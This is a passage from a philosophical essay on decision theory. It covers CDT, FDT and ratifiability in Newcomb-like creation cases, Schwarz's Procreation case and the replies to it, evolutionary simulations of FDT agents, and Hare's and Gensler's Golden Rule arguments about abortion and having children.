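P(s) = E[#(s)] / Σ E[#(s′)]

Here *s* is a state, #(s) is the number of times the process visits it, and the sum runs over all non-terminal states. The expectations are conditional on her following a given policy.

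A CDT agent with these beliefs considers what each act would cause at the state she is in, while holding fixed what happens at all the others. A policy is ratifiable if, when she expects to follow it, no act has better expected effects than the acts it gives her. Cooper and colleagues' results depend on the form of F:

| Condition on the dependence functions | Result |
|---|---|
| Every dependant is an exact copy | Every policy that was best beforehand is ratifiable under Generalised Thirding |
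| Each F is a polynomial that can be written with non-negative coefficients | The same holds in a model where the dependants simulate the agent a fixed number of times |
| Each F is continuous | In a series of ever closer simulation models, some ratifiable policies converge on the best ones |
| Each F is differentiable | Every policy that was best beforehand is ratifiable under Generalised Generalised Thirding |
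| An F may jump | In some problems, no theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions makes the best policy ratifiable |

The result for exact copies comes from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein (1997). Oesterheld and Conitzer later found that a policy is ratifiable if and only if the ex ante expected utility has no upward slope from it toward any act. Cooper and colleagues extend this condition to the polynomial and differentiable cases.

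Generalised Generalised Thirding applies even when no one simulates the agent. The agent gives each dependant a weight that reflects how strongly its behaviour responds to small changes in her policy, and multiplies the expected number of choosers at its states by that weight. A "transformation function" maps her act to what it becomes if she is that dependant. For example, her choice of one box might become a 60 per cent chance that Prometheus creates her.

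The two conditions in the last row are that a theory is faithful and that it is not fanciful. A faithful theory gives the agent some credence in being any exact copy of her that has a chance of existing, and treats her act as making the copy more likely to act the same way. A fanciful theory sometimes gives her credence in being in a state that has no chance of occurring. Generalised Generalised Thirding is faithful and not fanciful, but it applies only when the dependence is differentiable, so it does not cover a Prometheus who creates people certain to take one box but rejects anyone with even a tiny chance of taking both.

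Cooper and colleagues also assume that the dependants randomize independently once their policies are fixed, and prove that they cannot drop this assumption. A Prometheus who could foresee the result of the chooser's coin flip would violate it.

### A Prometheus who runs simulations

Suppose Prometheus runs one perfect simulation of each embryo's future choice. If the chooser expects to take one box, there will be one simulated and one created chooser, so Generalised Thirding gives s = 1/2. With m = 100, taking one box is then ratifiable if V is at least 0. If she expects to take both, Prometheus will reject the blueprint and there will be no created chooser, so s = 1. A committed two-boxer facing the boxes should therefore conclude that she is simulated, and taking one box will look better to her if V + 200 is positive. In Newcomb's problem, s stays at 1/2 because the real participant exists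 whatever the simulation does.

An inaccurate Prometheus can also fit the model. If he simulates one blueprint in five and tosses a fair coin for the rest, a = 0.6. When the chooser's policy is to take one box, the expected number of simulated choosers is 0.2 and the expected number of created ones is 0.6, so s = 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 1/4. Taking one box is then ratifiable if (V + 100)/4 ≥ 75, or equivalently V ≥ 200.

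Alternatively, he might simulate every blueprint and then act against the result 40 per cent of the time. Now s = 1/1.6 = 5/8, but the simulation's choice changes the chance of creation by only 0.2. Taking one box is ratifiable if 5/8 × 0.2 × (V + 100) is at least 3/8 × 100, which again requires V to be at least 200. The chooser's credences are very different in the two models, but the verdict is the same, as Cooper and colleagues' theorem implies.

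The threshold of 200 is higher than the 100 from comparing the two pure policies, because a pure policy is ratifiable only if the agent expects no gain from a small shift towards randomizing. At V = 100, the only ratifiable policy for a CDT agent with these beliefs is to toss a fair coin, which was also the best policy beforehand.

A ratifiable policy can still be a bad one. Suppose Prometheus runs two simulations and creates the person only if both take one box. If V is 1,000, a policy of taking one box is worth 1,100. But if the chooser expects to take both boxes, she believes that she is one of the two simulations and that the other will take both too. Her choice then makes no difference, so taking both is ratifiable even though that policy is worth nothing. In one of Cooper and colleagues' own examples, about a woman whose twin decides twice, the policy with the lowest expected utility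 is ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues prove that CDT can support the best policy, but not that a CDT agent will arrive at it.

Multiple simulations can also make some randomness better than always making the same choice. Neal considers a Newcomb predictor who runs three simulations and follows the majority. The best policy is to take one box with a probability of about 0.99983, which is worth eight cents more on average than always taking it. One stray choice rarely changes the majority, so a slight chance of taking the extra $1,000 adds more than it risks.

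These results are most persuasive when Prometheus runs simulations that hear Omega's speech and see the same boxes. If he only reads genes, a CDT agent can still reach the best policy through Generalised Generalised Thirding, but she must give some credence to being a guess in his mind. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might identify with anything that is sure to act as she does, whatever it is made of. Someone who thinks that a guess has no point of view will reject this and, like Katsaris, will be sure that she has already been born.

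## A father who followed the same rule

In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man is deciding whether to have a child, and knows that having one would make his life miserable. He would still rather live miserably than never have lived. He has reason to believe his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. *On Functional Decision Theory* argues that an FDT agent in his position should have the child, because if FDT recommended staying childless, his father would probably have stayed childless too. Nobody in this case predicts anything, whereas Prometheus examined the chooser's blueprint before she was born.

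Schwarz gives no figures, so suppose that a happy childless life is worth 10 to the son, a miserable life with a child is worth 3, and never existing is worth 0. Let q be the probability that his father's choice came from the same function as his own, working on the same input, and suppose that a father who decided in any other way would have had a child regardless. If the function returns "have a child", the son exists and his life is worth 3. If it returns "stay childless", he exists only if his father decided in some other way, so the expected value is 10(1 − q). An FDT agent should therefore have the child when q exceeds 0.7. Staying childless is worth 1 at q = 0.9 and 5 at q = 0.5.

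The threshold falls if a father who decided in some other way might also have stayed childless. If such a father would have had a child with probability r, the output "have a child" is worth 3[q + (1 − q)r] and the output "stay childless" is worth 10(1 − q)r. With r = 1/2, the son should have a child whenever q exceeds 7/13, or about 0.54.

Under CDT, the son should stay childless, because he gains 7 and cannot affect what his father did. EDT also recommends this, because he already knows that he exists. Updateless CDT does too, because the son had no policy when his father was deciding. It does recommend leaving box A behind when both boxes are transparent, but there the agent's policy helped to cause the prediction. Under FDT, the son's reason to have a child comes entirely from algorithmic dependence, as in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, except that the father decides before the son exists.

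Schwarz uses the case to challenge the argument from success. A person disposed to refuse to pay blackmailers benefits from that disposition, because blackmailers leave her alone. The son gets no such benefit from being an FDT agent. If he had been disposed to follow CDT and had the same father, he would still have been born, and he would have been happy.

### Is the case fair?

Heighn, who had defended FDT's verdict on Bomb, objected that Procreation punishes people for following FDT and not for what they decide. Once the case specifies that the father followed FDT, the best an FDT agent can get is a miserable life. A commenter on Schwarz's post similarly complained that CDT and FDT agents face different problems, because staying childless gives a CDT agent a good life but gives an FDT agent no life at all.

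This complaint assumes part of what is in dispute. Both sons have the same father, who had a child, and both can now choose between a life worth 3 and a life worth 10. Staying childless is worth less to the FDT agent only if his father's decision counts as varying with his own, and a causal decision theorist denies that it should.

Heighn also described the reverse case, in which the father followed CDT. Heighn argued that CDT agents would then not exist, because their fathers would have stayed childless, while FDT agents would be childless and happy. But a father who follows CDT stays childless whatever theory his son would have followed. If he has a son by mistake, that son will stay childless and be happy under either theory, so neither theory does better.

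Heighn's revised case, Procreation*, is a better test. In this version, the father followed the same theory as the son. FDT agents have children and live miserably, while CDT agents have no children, so there is no next generation of CDT agents. If never existing counts as 0, FDT scores 3 and CDT scores 0.

The comparison is less one-sided if fathers sometimes make mistakes. Suppose each father does the opposite of what his theory recommends 5 per cent of the time. Among 100 FDT families, 95 sons are born, and each has a life worth 3 if he follows the theory. Among 100 CDT families, only 5 are born, but each has a life worth 10. The FDT families average 2.85 per possible son, compared with 0.5 for the CDT families, but among sons who are actually born, those who follow CDT are far better off.

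Schwarz saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in the original case, and he was right, because the father there follows FDT whichever theory his son follows. In the revised case, FDT agents do better statistically, but only if we count sons who were never born as people who scored zero. People disagreed about Prometheus over the same question of whether to count them.

omnizoid, in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, replies to the charge of unfairness that FDT agents could do better, by following CDT and staying childless. Heighn answered that the son is choosing whether to have a child, and that following CDT was never one of his options. omnizoid accepts that this is the choice but thinks it changes nothing, since the question is which theory gives the son good advice about it. People who take CDT's advice live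 happily, and people who take FDT's advice are miserable.

A reader suggested that omnizoid could avoid the dispute about fairness by making the same point with Parfit's hitchhiker once she has reached the city. omnizoid replied that the hitchhiker had an earlier chance to act, because she was already making decisions in the desert. Precommitment was the main argument for updateless choice, but the son never had a chance to commit himself before his father decided.

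### One run or two

Another critic told Heighn that the son in the revised case already exists, so FDT beats CDT only if he cares how many possible histories contain him. Heighn replied that the decision function runs first in the father, and then in the son only if its output is "have a child". If the output is "stay childless", the son never exists. Heighn added that if the son exists and must decide as his father did, he will have a child, so there is little left for him to decide.

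The last remark applies only when q is 1. If the father might have decided differently, the son still has a choice to make.

Counting the runs also weakens the case for having a child, because the father's run matters too. If the function returns "have a child", father and son each have a life worth 3, for a total of 6. If it returns "stay childless", the father alone has a life worth 10. Having a child is better for the son, but staying childless is better for the father and gives the higher total. FDT favours having the child in Procreation because the chooser knows that he is the son.

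If the father faced exactly the same choice, he too must have had reason to believe that his existence depended on an earlier run of the function. A commenter on Schwarz's post followed this regress back to a first ancestor, who had no such parent and so no reason to make himself miserable. The commenter concluded that no FDT agent could ever face the problem. Schwarz answered that the case doesn't require perfect links between the generations or a first ancestor who knows he is the first. The function takes a person's beliefs as input, so a first ancestor who thinks he probably had an FDT father gives it the same input as his descendants do.

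### A family of N generations

The commenter who traced the family back to a first ancestor did not calculate how the verdict depends on the number of generations, so this derivation is new. It keeps the values 10, 3 and 0. A founder exists whatever the family does, each person can have one child, and the count stops after generation N. Everyone runs the same function, and nobody knows which generation he is in.

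A universalizer compares two rules. If everyone has a child, N people each have a life worth 3, for a total of 3N. If everyone stays childless, only the founder exists, with a life worth 10. The first rule gives a higher total when N is at least 4. The average is 3 under the first rule and 10 under the second, so the first rule never gives a higher average, however long the family lasts.

A self-interested FDT agent who doesn't know his generation gets the same threshold as the universalizer who maximizes the total. Suppose he considers himself equally likely to be in each of the family's N places, before taking into account that he exists. If the function returns "have a child", he exists whichever place is his, and his expected value is 3. If it returns "stay childless", he exists only if he is the founder, and his expected value is 10/N. This agrees with the earlier threshold for q, because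 the probability that an earlier run of the function determines whether he exists is (N − 1)/N, or about 0.67 for three generations and 0.75 for four.

A rule can also include chance. Suppose each person has a child with probability p, and the generations randomize independently. Generation k then exists with probability p to the power k − 1, and a life is worth 10 − 7p on average. The expected total is

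T(p) = 10 + 3(p + p² + … + pᴺ⁻¹) − 7pᴺ

| Generations counted | Total if everyone has a child | Total if nobody does | Best value of p | Expected total at that p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 0.21 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 0.55 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 0.78 | 13.0 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 0.93 | 15.2 |
| 6 | 18 | 10 | 1 | 18 |

Even with two generations, a rule that gives some chance of having a child produces more total value than one that gives none, because the founder loses 7 by having a child, but a child who then stays childless has a life worth 10. Having a child with certainty is the best rule only when there are at least six generations (N ≥ 6). The average value of a life, 10 − 7p, is still highest when p, the chance of having a child, is 0.

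### When people know their generation

Now suppose each person knows his generation number. The founder gives the function the input "generation 1", and his son gives it "generation 2". Under the act version of FDT, the son varies only the output for generation 2. That output determines whether he is miserable and whether he has a child, but his own existence depended on the output for generation 1. So if he cares only about himself, he should stay childless. The same reasoning applies to every later generation, and the founder never had a selfish reason to have a child.

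The policy version gives self-interested people the same advice. Each person's favourite plan is for his ancestors to have children and for him to have none. Someone in generation 3 wants generations 1 and 2 to have children and generation 3 to stay childless, while someone in generation 2 wants only generation 1 to have children. If they all follow FDT without mistakes, only the founder will exist.

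One commenter on Schwarz's post cited this difference as an objection to the original case. The son's existence depends on the decision and the father's does not, so they cannot have faced the same choice, and the son's decision need not match his father's. Schwarz replied that the son only has *reason to believe* that his father faced the same choice. This reply works if the son is unsure what his father knew. If the son is sure that his father did not think his own existence was at stake, q is close to 0 and the son should stay childless.

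An FDT agent could still argue that the outputs for neighbouring generations vary together, since a procedure that returns "stay childless" for generation 8 would hardly return "have a child" for generation 7 merely because the number is lower. Schwarz had already asked whether we can hold FDT's output in one problem fixed when we suppose that its output in another is different. If we can't, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of choosing a different act in a different problem.

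In this case, people in different generations have relevantly different reasons. The founder knows that no run of the function produced him. Someone in generation 2 can work out that his father decided as a founder, someone in generation 3 can work out how generation 2 would then decide, and so on. If they all reason this far, each can hold the earlier outputs fixed. If they ignore their generation number, the outputs may well vary together, and the argument for having children applies again.

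Knowing one's generation has the opposite effect on people who want the highest total for the family. They can plan for every generation except the last to have a child, for a total of 3(N − 1) + 10. With four generations this is 19, compared with 13.0 for the best rule that treats everyone alike. Whether anyone should care about such totals is a question for the ethics of having children.

### Natural selection in the father's place

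Very few people have a father who followed FDT, but everyone has ancestors who reproduced. The second half of *You're in Newcomb's Box* replaces Prometheus with natural selection, which it calls Azathoth. Selection has produced people whose traits lead to many descendants, so HonoreDB offers "Because you're going to have lots of children" as a new answer to "Why do I exist?" If an agent should take one box from Prometheus, she should apparently also try to have as many descendants as possible, even by cheating or murder. HonoreDB suggests that an agent weigh a lower chance of having existed against everything else she values, so that she would make some sacrifices to Azathoth without giving up everything.

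HonoreDB did not want readers to live this way and asked them to refute the argument, but rejected two quick replies. The first was that modern people no longer live in the environment that shaped human genes. HonoreDB answered that evolution has not stopped, and that people at any time in history could have talked themselves out of having children. The second was that nobody can bargain with a process that has no mind. HonoreDB answered that a physical law could fill the boxes in Newcomb's problem as well as a predictor could.

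The best objection in the comments was that selection contains no model of the chooser. Prometheus predicted what a person would do by examining their blueprint. Selection only leaves behind the descendants of those who reproduced, and no part of the process runs a computation like the chooser's. Staying childless therefore does not make a person less likely to have been born. The commenter allowed that one's parents might be an exception, since they could have made a similar decision.

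HonoreDB replied with a predictor who finds the past player most like the chooser, without modelling anyone, and fills the box if that player took one box. Another commenter replaced the past player with the chooser's parents, and supposed that people choose as their parents did 95 per cent of the time. In the ordinary version of the problem, this predictor is as good as one who is 95 per cent accurate, and taking one box is worth $950,000 on average. But if only people whose parents took one box are born, the $1 million is there for everyone who faces the boxes. About 95 per cent of them will take one box, and the other 5 per cent will take both and leave with an extra $1,000.

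Someone answered that the same reasoning would lead an agent to take both transparent boxes, which repeats the dispute about treating existence as evidence. The 95 per cent figure also leaves open whether parents and children choose alike because they reason alike or because they share genes that influence what they want. Under FDT, the child's choice is relevant to the parent's only if the first explanation is correct.

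Even if the dependence were complete, HonoreDB's conclusion would be too strong. A chooser's existence required each of her ancestors to have at least one child, but not as many as they could. A first-born child owes her existence to a policy of having one child, and a fifth-born to a policy of having at least five. Neither owes it to a policy of cheating or murder, except in the unusual case where an ancestor reproduced by those means.

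### From the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem

One commenter on HonoreDB's post argued that the Azathoth problem has the same structure as the smoking lesion, a standard example in decision theory. In that example, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion, or in some versions a gene, makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. The commenter compared smoking to acting well in defiance of one's drives, and the lesion to genes that incline people to act this way and that made their carriers less likely to be born.

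Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, gives a numerical example of the gene version. In it, 75 per cent of smokers have the gene, compared with 10 per cent of non-smokers. Cancer develops in 80 per cent of people with the gene and 20 per cent of people without it. Smoking is worth 5 and cancer is worth −100. Given that an agent smokes, her probability of cancer is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, so smoking is worth −60 under EDT. Given that she does not smoke, the probability is 0.26, so abstaining is worth −26. EDT therefore recommends abstaining, while CDT and FDT recommend smoking. The theories differ here for the same reasons as in the vitamin case.

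One commenter replied that a lesion produces only an urge, which an agent can notice and ignore, whereas the money in Newcomb's problem is linked to her final decision. Having children seemed to this commenter more like Newcomb's problem. Another answered that a person's decision is linked to whether her genes are passed on after her, but not to whether they were passed on before her.

Defenders of the Azathoth argument then argued from genes instead of people. They imagined a gene that leads its carriers to decide against reproducing. If a chooser's decision shows what the gene does, deciding against children implies that her ancestors with the gene decided against them too. The answer was that she exists, so any ancestors who carried the gene did reproduce, whatever its usual effect.

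Neal moves from the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem in small steps, which provides a way to test this comparison. In the first problem, the lesion affects how much people want to smoke. In the second, everybody wants to smoke equally and knows that smoking is harmless, and the lesion instead affects which decision rule people use. People with the lesion tend to reason like causal decision theorists and smoke, so an agent can't tell from a prior urge whether she has it. Neal thinks that she should still smoke. An EDT agent would pay a small sum to find out whether she had the lesion and would then smoke either way, which Neal considers clearly irrational.

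The third problem is an "impersonal" version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor makes one prediction for a whole population. Suppose the players are the adults of Toronto. They know that 80 per cent of them would make one choice and 20 per cent the other, but not which choice is the popular one. The predictor has sampled some of them and puts $1,000,000 in everyone's opaque box if most would take one box. A typical Torontonian who takes one box should be 80 per cent confident that the million is there. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. Neal concludes that a player should take both.

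The last problem is Newcomb's problem itself, with a predictor who uses ordinary facts about people, such as their background or what they have read. Neal recommends taking both boxes here too, because the choice and the prediction have common causes, even if nobody can list them. The recommendation changes only when the predictor simulates the chooser's thoughts.

Neal is defending CDT, so these verdicts do not settle what an FDT agent should do, but the steps help show where another instance of her function might appear. The first two problems contain no other instance, since a lesion that causes a person to reason in a certain way does not itself reason. In the Toronto problem, the people in the sample have already made the same decision. If some of them reason as the chooser does, an FDT agent should treat their choices as varying with hers, just as Molly treats the votes of her similarity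 group.

Genes are like the lesion. They may influence how much a person wants children, or even how she decides, but they are causes of her decision function, not instances of it. Parents who thought carefully about whether to have a child are more like the people in the Toronto sample. Descent alone therefore gives a person only a correlation with the process that selected her genes. Her decision depends algorithmically on her parents' decision only to the extent that they reached theirs by reasoning like hers from beliefs like hers. If her parents never considered whether to have a child, q is close to 0.

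Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, finds a similar dividing line without using FDT. Sjölander imagines a policymaker who can change the decision theory that a whole population follows, for example through education, and asks which theory would give people the highest average utility. In the smoking lesion, people's theory affects them only through what they do, and CDT does better than EDT. In Newcomb's problem, their theory may also affect the prediction. Let Δ be how much the probability of a two-box prediction rises when people follow CDT instead of EDT. With the usual prizes, CDT does better if Δ is below 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.001, and EDT does better if Δ is above it.

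The same test applies to births. If the policymaker taught everyone alive today to stay childless, their ancestors would still have had the same children, so no one now alive would have been less likely to be born. The test also separates the two versions of Procreation. In Schwarz's version, the policymaker changes only the sons' theory, and the sons who learn CDT are better off. In Heighn's version, she changes the theory of fathers and sons together, and the lesson affects who is born.

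William MacAskill objects that FDT has to draw a sharp line somewhere along such a series. Suppose a physical condition causes people to take one box and also causes the money to be there. FDT recommends taking both boxes, as in the smoking lesion. Now suppose another agent looks at the condition and puts the money in the box. MacAskill expects a defender of FDT to switch to one box, and finds it implausible that such a small change should matter. Heighn denies that the recommendation would change, because the second agent reads a cause of the decision, not the decision procedure. omnizoid answers that the agent is still predicting what the chooser's brain will do, and that it seems "flatly irrelevant" whether the agent runs the same algorithm to do it.

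Heighn is right about the case as MacAskill describes it, since the condition comes before the decision function and does not depend on its output. omnizoid's version, in which the agent examines how the brain will decide, is closer to Newcomb's problem. Other cases fall between these two, but FDT's valuations need not change abruptly across them. In Procreation, staying childless is worth 3.1 at q = 0.69 and 2.9 at q = 0.71, compared with 3 for having a child. The recommendation changes at q = 0.7, near which the two options are almost equally good. This assumes that a number such as q can represent how alike two procedures are, and FDT has no agreed method for measuring that.

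### FDT in an evolving population

Selection can favour a way of deciding even if nobody has a reason to obey it. Topper tested whether it would favour FDT by simulating populations of agents that repeatedly play a game. After each generation, the program copies 1 per cent of the agents and removes 1 per cent. Agents that have earned more utility are more likely to be copied, and those that have earned less are more likely to be removed. The program also gives a random type to 0.1 per cent of the agents to simulate mutation.

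The first game is a Prisoner's Dilemma among 10,000 agents, split equally into three types. Defectors, who represent CDT agents, always defect, Cooperators always cooperate, and FDT agents choose based on a signal of their opponent's type. Every agent receives such a signal before each game, and it is correct 90 per cent of the time. FDT agents cooperate when it indicates another FDT agent and defect otherwise. If both players cooperate, they get 7 each, and if both defect, they get 4 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets 1. In the first generation, the expected payoff per game is 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for Defectors and 3.1 for Cooperators.

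FDT agents came to dominate the population. They did so again in six further runs with random payoffs, and when Topper reduced the signal's accuracy to as low as about 65 per cent. At 60 per cent and below, FDT agents never found cooperation worthwhile, so they behaved like Defectors and did just as well as them.

FDT agents also took over, though more slowly, when CDT agents began with a large majority. Topper concludes that CDT is vulnerable to invasion, but selection contributed little to the early spread of FDT agents. While they were rare, they defected like everyone else and had no advantage. They spread at first because mutation assigns the types evenly, which pushes a population towards equal shares whichever type is better. FDT agents began to cooperate only when the two groups were about the same size. Without mutation, the ratio of CDT to FDT agents stayed at about nine to one.

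The second game uses transparent boxes that can hold 10,000 and 1,000, with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time. FDT agents average 9,910 and CDT agents average 1,100, so FDT agents spread quickly, even in a population that began entirely CDT. When Topper chose the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT agents quickly dominated in three runs out of six.

In the third game, everyone tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess between 0 and 100. Some agents guess at random, and the others calculate. An FDT agent assumes that all FDT agents will guess as she does, while a CDT agent leaves other CDT agents out of her estimate. In the first round, FDT agents guess 21.05, which is the correct answer, and CDT agents guess 23.68. The population settled at about 78 per cent FDT and 22 per cent CDT, because both types guess 0 once the random guessers have gone. Topper admits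 that these CDT agents are rather shallow, since a better one could model her fellow CDT agents without supposing that her own guess affects theirs.

The result for the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on signals that nobody can fake. Suppose a new type gives off the FDT signal and always defects. In a population almost entirely of FDT agents, it would earn 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 per game, while the FDT agents earned 6.7. Topper's populations contain no such type. They also contain no CDT agents who care about their opponents, which Schwarz thinks evolution may have produced instead of FDT agents. With these payoffs, a CDT agent who valued her opponent's utility as much as her own would cooperate, because cooperating always raises the pair's total by 3. If she cared only about opponents who seemed to be of her own type, she would behave like Topper's FDT agents.

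Topper's agents also never decide whether to reproduce. The program copies those with the most utility, so the agents that do best also leave the most descendants. In Procreation, the happiest life is the one without children, so those who do best leave no descendants. If Topper's program copied agents according to the values of 10 and 3, the childless type would spread. If the agents had to have children themselves, the childless type would die out after one generation, and a type that had children out of habit would do as well as one that had them because of FDT.

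## Having children and being glad to have been born

In Schwarz's Procreation case, the son has a reason to have a child only if his decision and his father's came from the same function. Some moral philosophers draw conclusions about having children from our own births without assuming this link. They ask whether a person can consistently be glad that her parents had her and think that she may choose not to have children.

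### Hare's extension of the Golden Rule

Hare (1975), in *Abortion and the Golden Rule*, sets aside the question of whether a fetus is a person. Hare compares it to asking whether roller skates are wheeled vehicles under a law that bans such vehicles from a park. Inspecting the skates more closely will not help, because someone has to decide what the law should cover. For Hare, abortion raises a moral problem because a pregnancy will probably produce someone like the rest of us if nobody ends it. The argument has four premises:

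1. We should do to others as we wish them to do to us.
2. The rule covers the past as well as the future, and actual as well as imagined treatment, so we should do to others what we are glad they did to us.
3. We are glad that nobody ended the pregnancy that led to our birth.
4. Like cases call for like moral judgements, and another pregnancy is relevantly like ours if it would produce someone who was glad to be alive.

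Hare concludes that, other things being equal, we should not end such a pregnancy. But the mother's interests also count, and Hare expects them to prevail in most of the cases in which liberals approve of abortion. The result is a presumption against abortion that is fairly easy to rebut.

The argument also applies to people who are not glad to have been born. Hare says that even they wish that, if they had been going to be glad, nobody had aborted them.

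### From gladness to duty

The second premise derives an instruction from a feeling about the past. Gensler (1986) objects in *A Kantian Argument Against Abortion* that this step is invalid. Someone whose parents gave her hundreds of presents every Christmas may be glad that they did. Consistency may require her to think it would be good to do the same for her own children, but it does not require her to think she has a duty to.

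People can also be glad of the results of a wrong. A man who owes his fortune to an uncle's forged will may be glad of the forgery without thinking that anyone should forge wills. Hare can answer this example, because the Golden Rule takes everyone affected into account, and the rightful heirs lost what the nephew gained. The presents are harder to answer, since they harmed nobody. To derive a duty from them, Hare also needs the principle that we ought to do whatever is best for everyone, taken together. Utilitarians accept that principle, but many people who accept the Golden Rule do not.

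Being glad to have been born may not amount to willing one's own existence. A contributor to AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer readers' questions, points out that most people are happy to be alive, but that a rational being need not will that she exist.

### Asking only people who were born

Only people who were born can say whether they are glad to have been born, which could bias the answer in two ways. The first is ordinary selection. Suppose 1,000 women are pregnant, and 100 of them end their pregnancies because they expect the child to have a hard life. If 855 of the other 900 children grow up glad to be alive, a survey of them will show that 95 per cent are glad. Perhaps only 60 of the 100 who were never born would have been. Hare's rule can allow for this, since it depends on the life this particular pregnancy would lead to, and the survey is only rough evidence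 about that.

The second possible bias would remain even if every life were happy. The survey can include people who regret being born, but it cannot include anyone who is sorry or relieved never to have been born. Whether this leaves anyone out depends on whether merely possible people, who will exist only if we act in a certain way, have interests that we can harm.

Hare thinks that if existing would have been good for someone, then not existing harmed him, although he never suffered. He adds that it would be odd to conclude that abortion cannot be wrong merely from the fact that it removes the person it would have wronged. It would also be odd to say that we treat the next generation badly if we release enough radiation to halve its size, but not if we release enough to prevent it altogether.

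These arguments are weaker than they look. A person who declines to make a promise cannot break it, and nobody thinks she has found an easy way to avoid wrongdoing. Radiation that halved the size of the next generation would probably make the survivors ill, which is enough to explain why we would have treated them badly. If the survivors were healthy and content, it would be less clear that we had treated them badly.

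*The Conception of Possible People* (Davies 1984) proposes assessing each outcome by the interests of only the people who exist in it. Parents who save money for a future child's clothes protect that child's interests if the child is born. If no child is born, they have protected nobody's and can spend the money on something else. On this view, conceiving a child whose life will be nothing but misery is wrong, because the child will exist and have an interest in not existing. Conceiving a happy child is neutral, and not conceiving one wrongs nobody.

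The view fits what many people believe about having children, but it treats happiness and misery differently. Hare treats them alike, so he has to count the happiness of people who never live. The question here is whether the chooser should count someone else's possible absence, while the disagreement over Prometheus was about whether she should count her own.

### A duty to conceive

If Hare is right about possible people, the argument extends to conception. Hare is glad that his parents had intercourse without contraception and that they did not end the pregnancy, and he accepts that this creates some duty to have children. It makes no difference that the egg and sperm are still in separate places. If I have a duty to open a door that needs two keys, my duty is the same whether one key is already in the lock or both are in my pocket.

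This second duty weakens the case against abortion, because ending one pregnancy may allow another child to be born. Hare suggests that we choose as if we had to live the lives of everyone affected, one after another, in random order. Suppose a pregnancy has an 80 per cent chance of producing a child, the parents will try for another child only if they end it, and that attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success. If either life would be worth 10, continuing is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and ending the pregnancy is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. If illness during the pregnancy means that the first child's life would be worth only 2, continuing is worth 1.6, so the parents should end the pregnancy and try again. These calculations omit the mother's interests, which could make ending the pregnancy the better choice in the first case too.

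Hare gives three reasons why abortion is still harder to justify than contraception. An established pregnancy is much more likely to lead to a birth than a single act of intercourse. A couple who do not conceive now can try again five minutes later, whereas ending a pregnancy delays the next child much longer. Parents also become attached to a child in the womb.

The duty to conceive also has a limit, since each new person may impose burdens on the others. Suppose that when n people share an island, each life is worth 10 − n/100. The total is greatest at 500 people, whose lives are each worth 5. The next person's life would be worth 4.99, but the 500 people already there would lose 0.01 each, or 5 altogether, so Hare would stop at 500. With 900 people, each life would be worth 1, and the total would fall from 2,500 to 900. Each person could still be glad to have been born, but this would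 not show that their parents had been right to have them. That depends on the comparison of totals, and someone who rejects such comparisons will need another reason for stopping.

### Gensler's consistency argument

Gensler wants a stronger conclusion about abortion that does not imply a duty to conceive. The argument starts from what a person thinks is permissible instead of what she is glad of. If she is consistent and thinks it is all right to do something to another person, she will also think it is all right for someone to do it to her in similar circumstances, and so will consent to the idea of someone doing it. So if she thinks abortion is normally permissible, she will consent to the idea of her mother having aborted her. Most people do not consent to this, so they cannot consistently think abortion is normally permissible.

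This avoids the objection about Christmas presents. A woman who thinks it is acceptable for parents to give few presents can consent to the idea of having received few, no matter how glad she is about the ones she got.

A fetus cannot consent, so the relevant consent is how a person feels now about an imagined past. Gensler imagines a pregnant woman who considers taking a drug that would leave her child blind for life. Most people object to the idea of their own mothers having done this at any stage of pregnancy. Gensler then replaces the drug with one that kills the fetus. Someone who objects to blinding and killing at every age, but approves of having been killed before birth, would have what Gensler calls bizarre desires.

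Wilson (1988), in *On a Kantian Argument Against Abortion*, questions the step from thinking an act permissible to consenting to it. It isn't wrong to put sugar in Wilson's coffee, yet Wilson dislikes sweet coffee and does not consent to it. Weakening "consent" to "approve" doesn't help. If approving of an act means only not thinking it wrong, a defender of abortion can approve of the idea of her own mother having had one. If it means more, she can withhold approval and still think the act permissible. She may be very glad that her mother continued the pregnancy and also think her mother was free to end it.

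Wilson also argues that nobody can consent to an event that did not happen and can no longer happen. This is a less serious problem for Gensler, because people plainly do have attitudes to such events, as anyone would who learned that her mother had nearly taken the blinding drug.

The argument also seems to apply to contraception and abstinence, since most people don't welcome the idea of their parents never having conceived them. Gensler admits to this reaction but gives it up, because a general ban on failing to conceive would lead to a starving, overcrowded world, which he cannot will. Consistency then requires him to accept, "with hesitation", that his parents could permissibly have conceived someone else a month later. He keeps his objection to having been aborted, because a general ban on abortion would not have the same result.

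Wilson replies that Gensler's argument now depends on consequences, and that the bad consequences follow only if people have as many children as they can. A rule that every couple who can should have two children would not overcrowd the world. Gensler's reason for rejecting a duty to conceive therefore does not rule out a modest one.

Others can avoid the argument's conclusion by making a revision like Gensler's. Someone whose moral belief conflicts with their reaction to their own case can change either one. Gensler changes his reaction about conception, but expects defenders of abortion to change their moral belief. A woman who has good reasons for thinking abortion permissible can instead change her reaction, and come to accept, with hesitation, that her mother could permissibly have had one.

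### If nobody had children

Universalizing can also produce a duty to have children when we consider future consequences. If everyone remained childless, the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to care for them, and humanity would end. So it may seem wrong for anyone to choose to remain childless.

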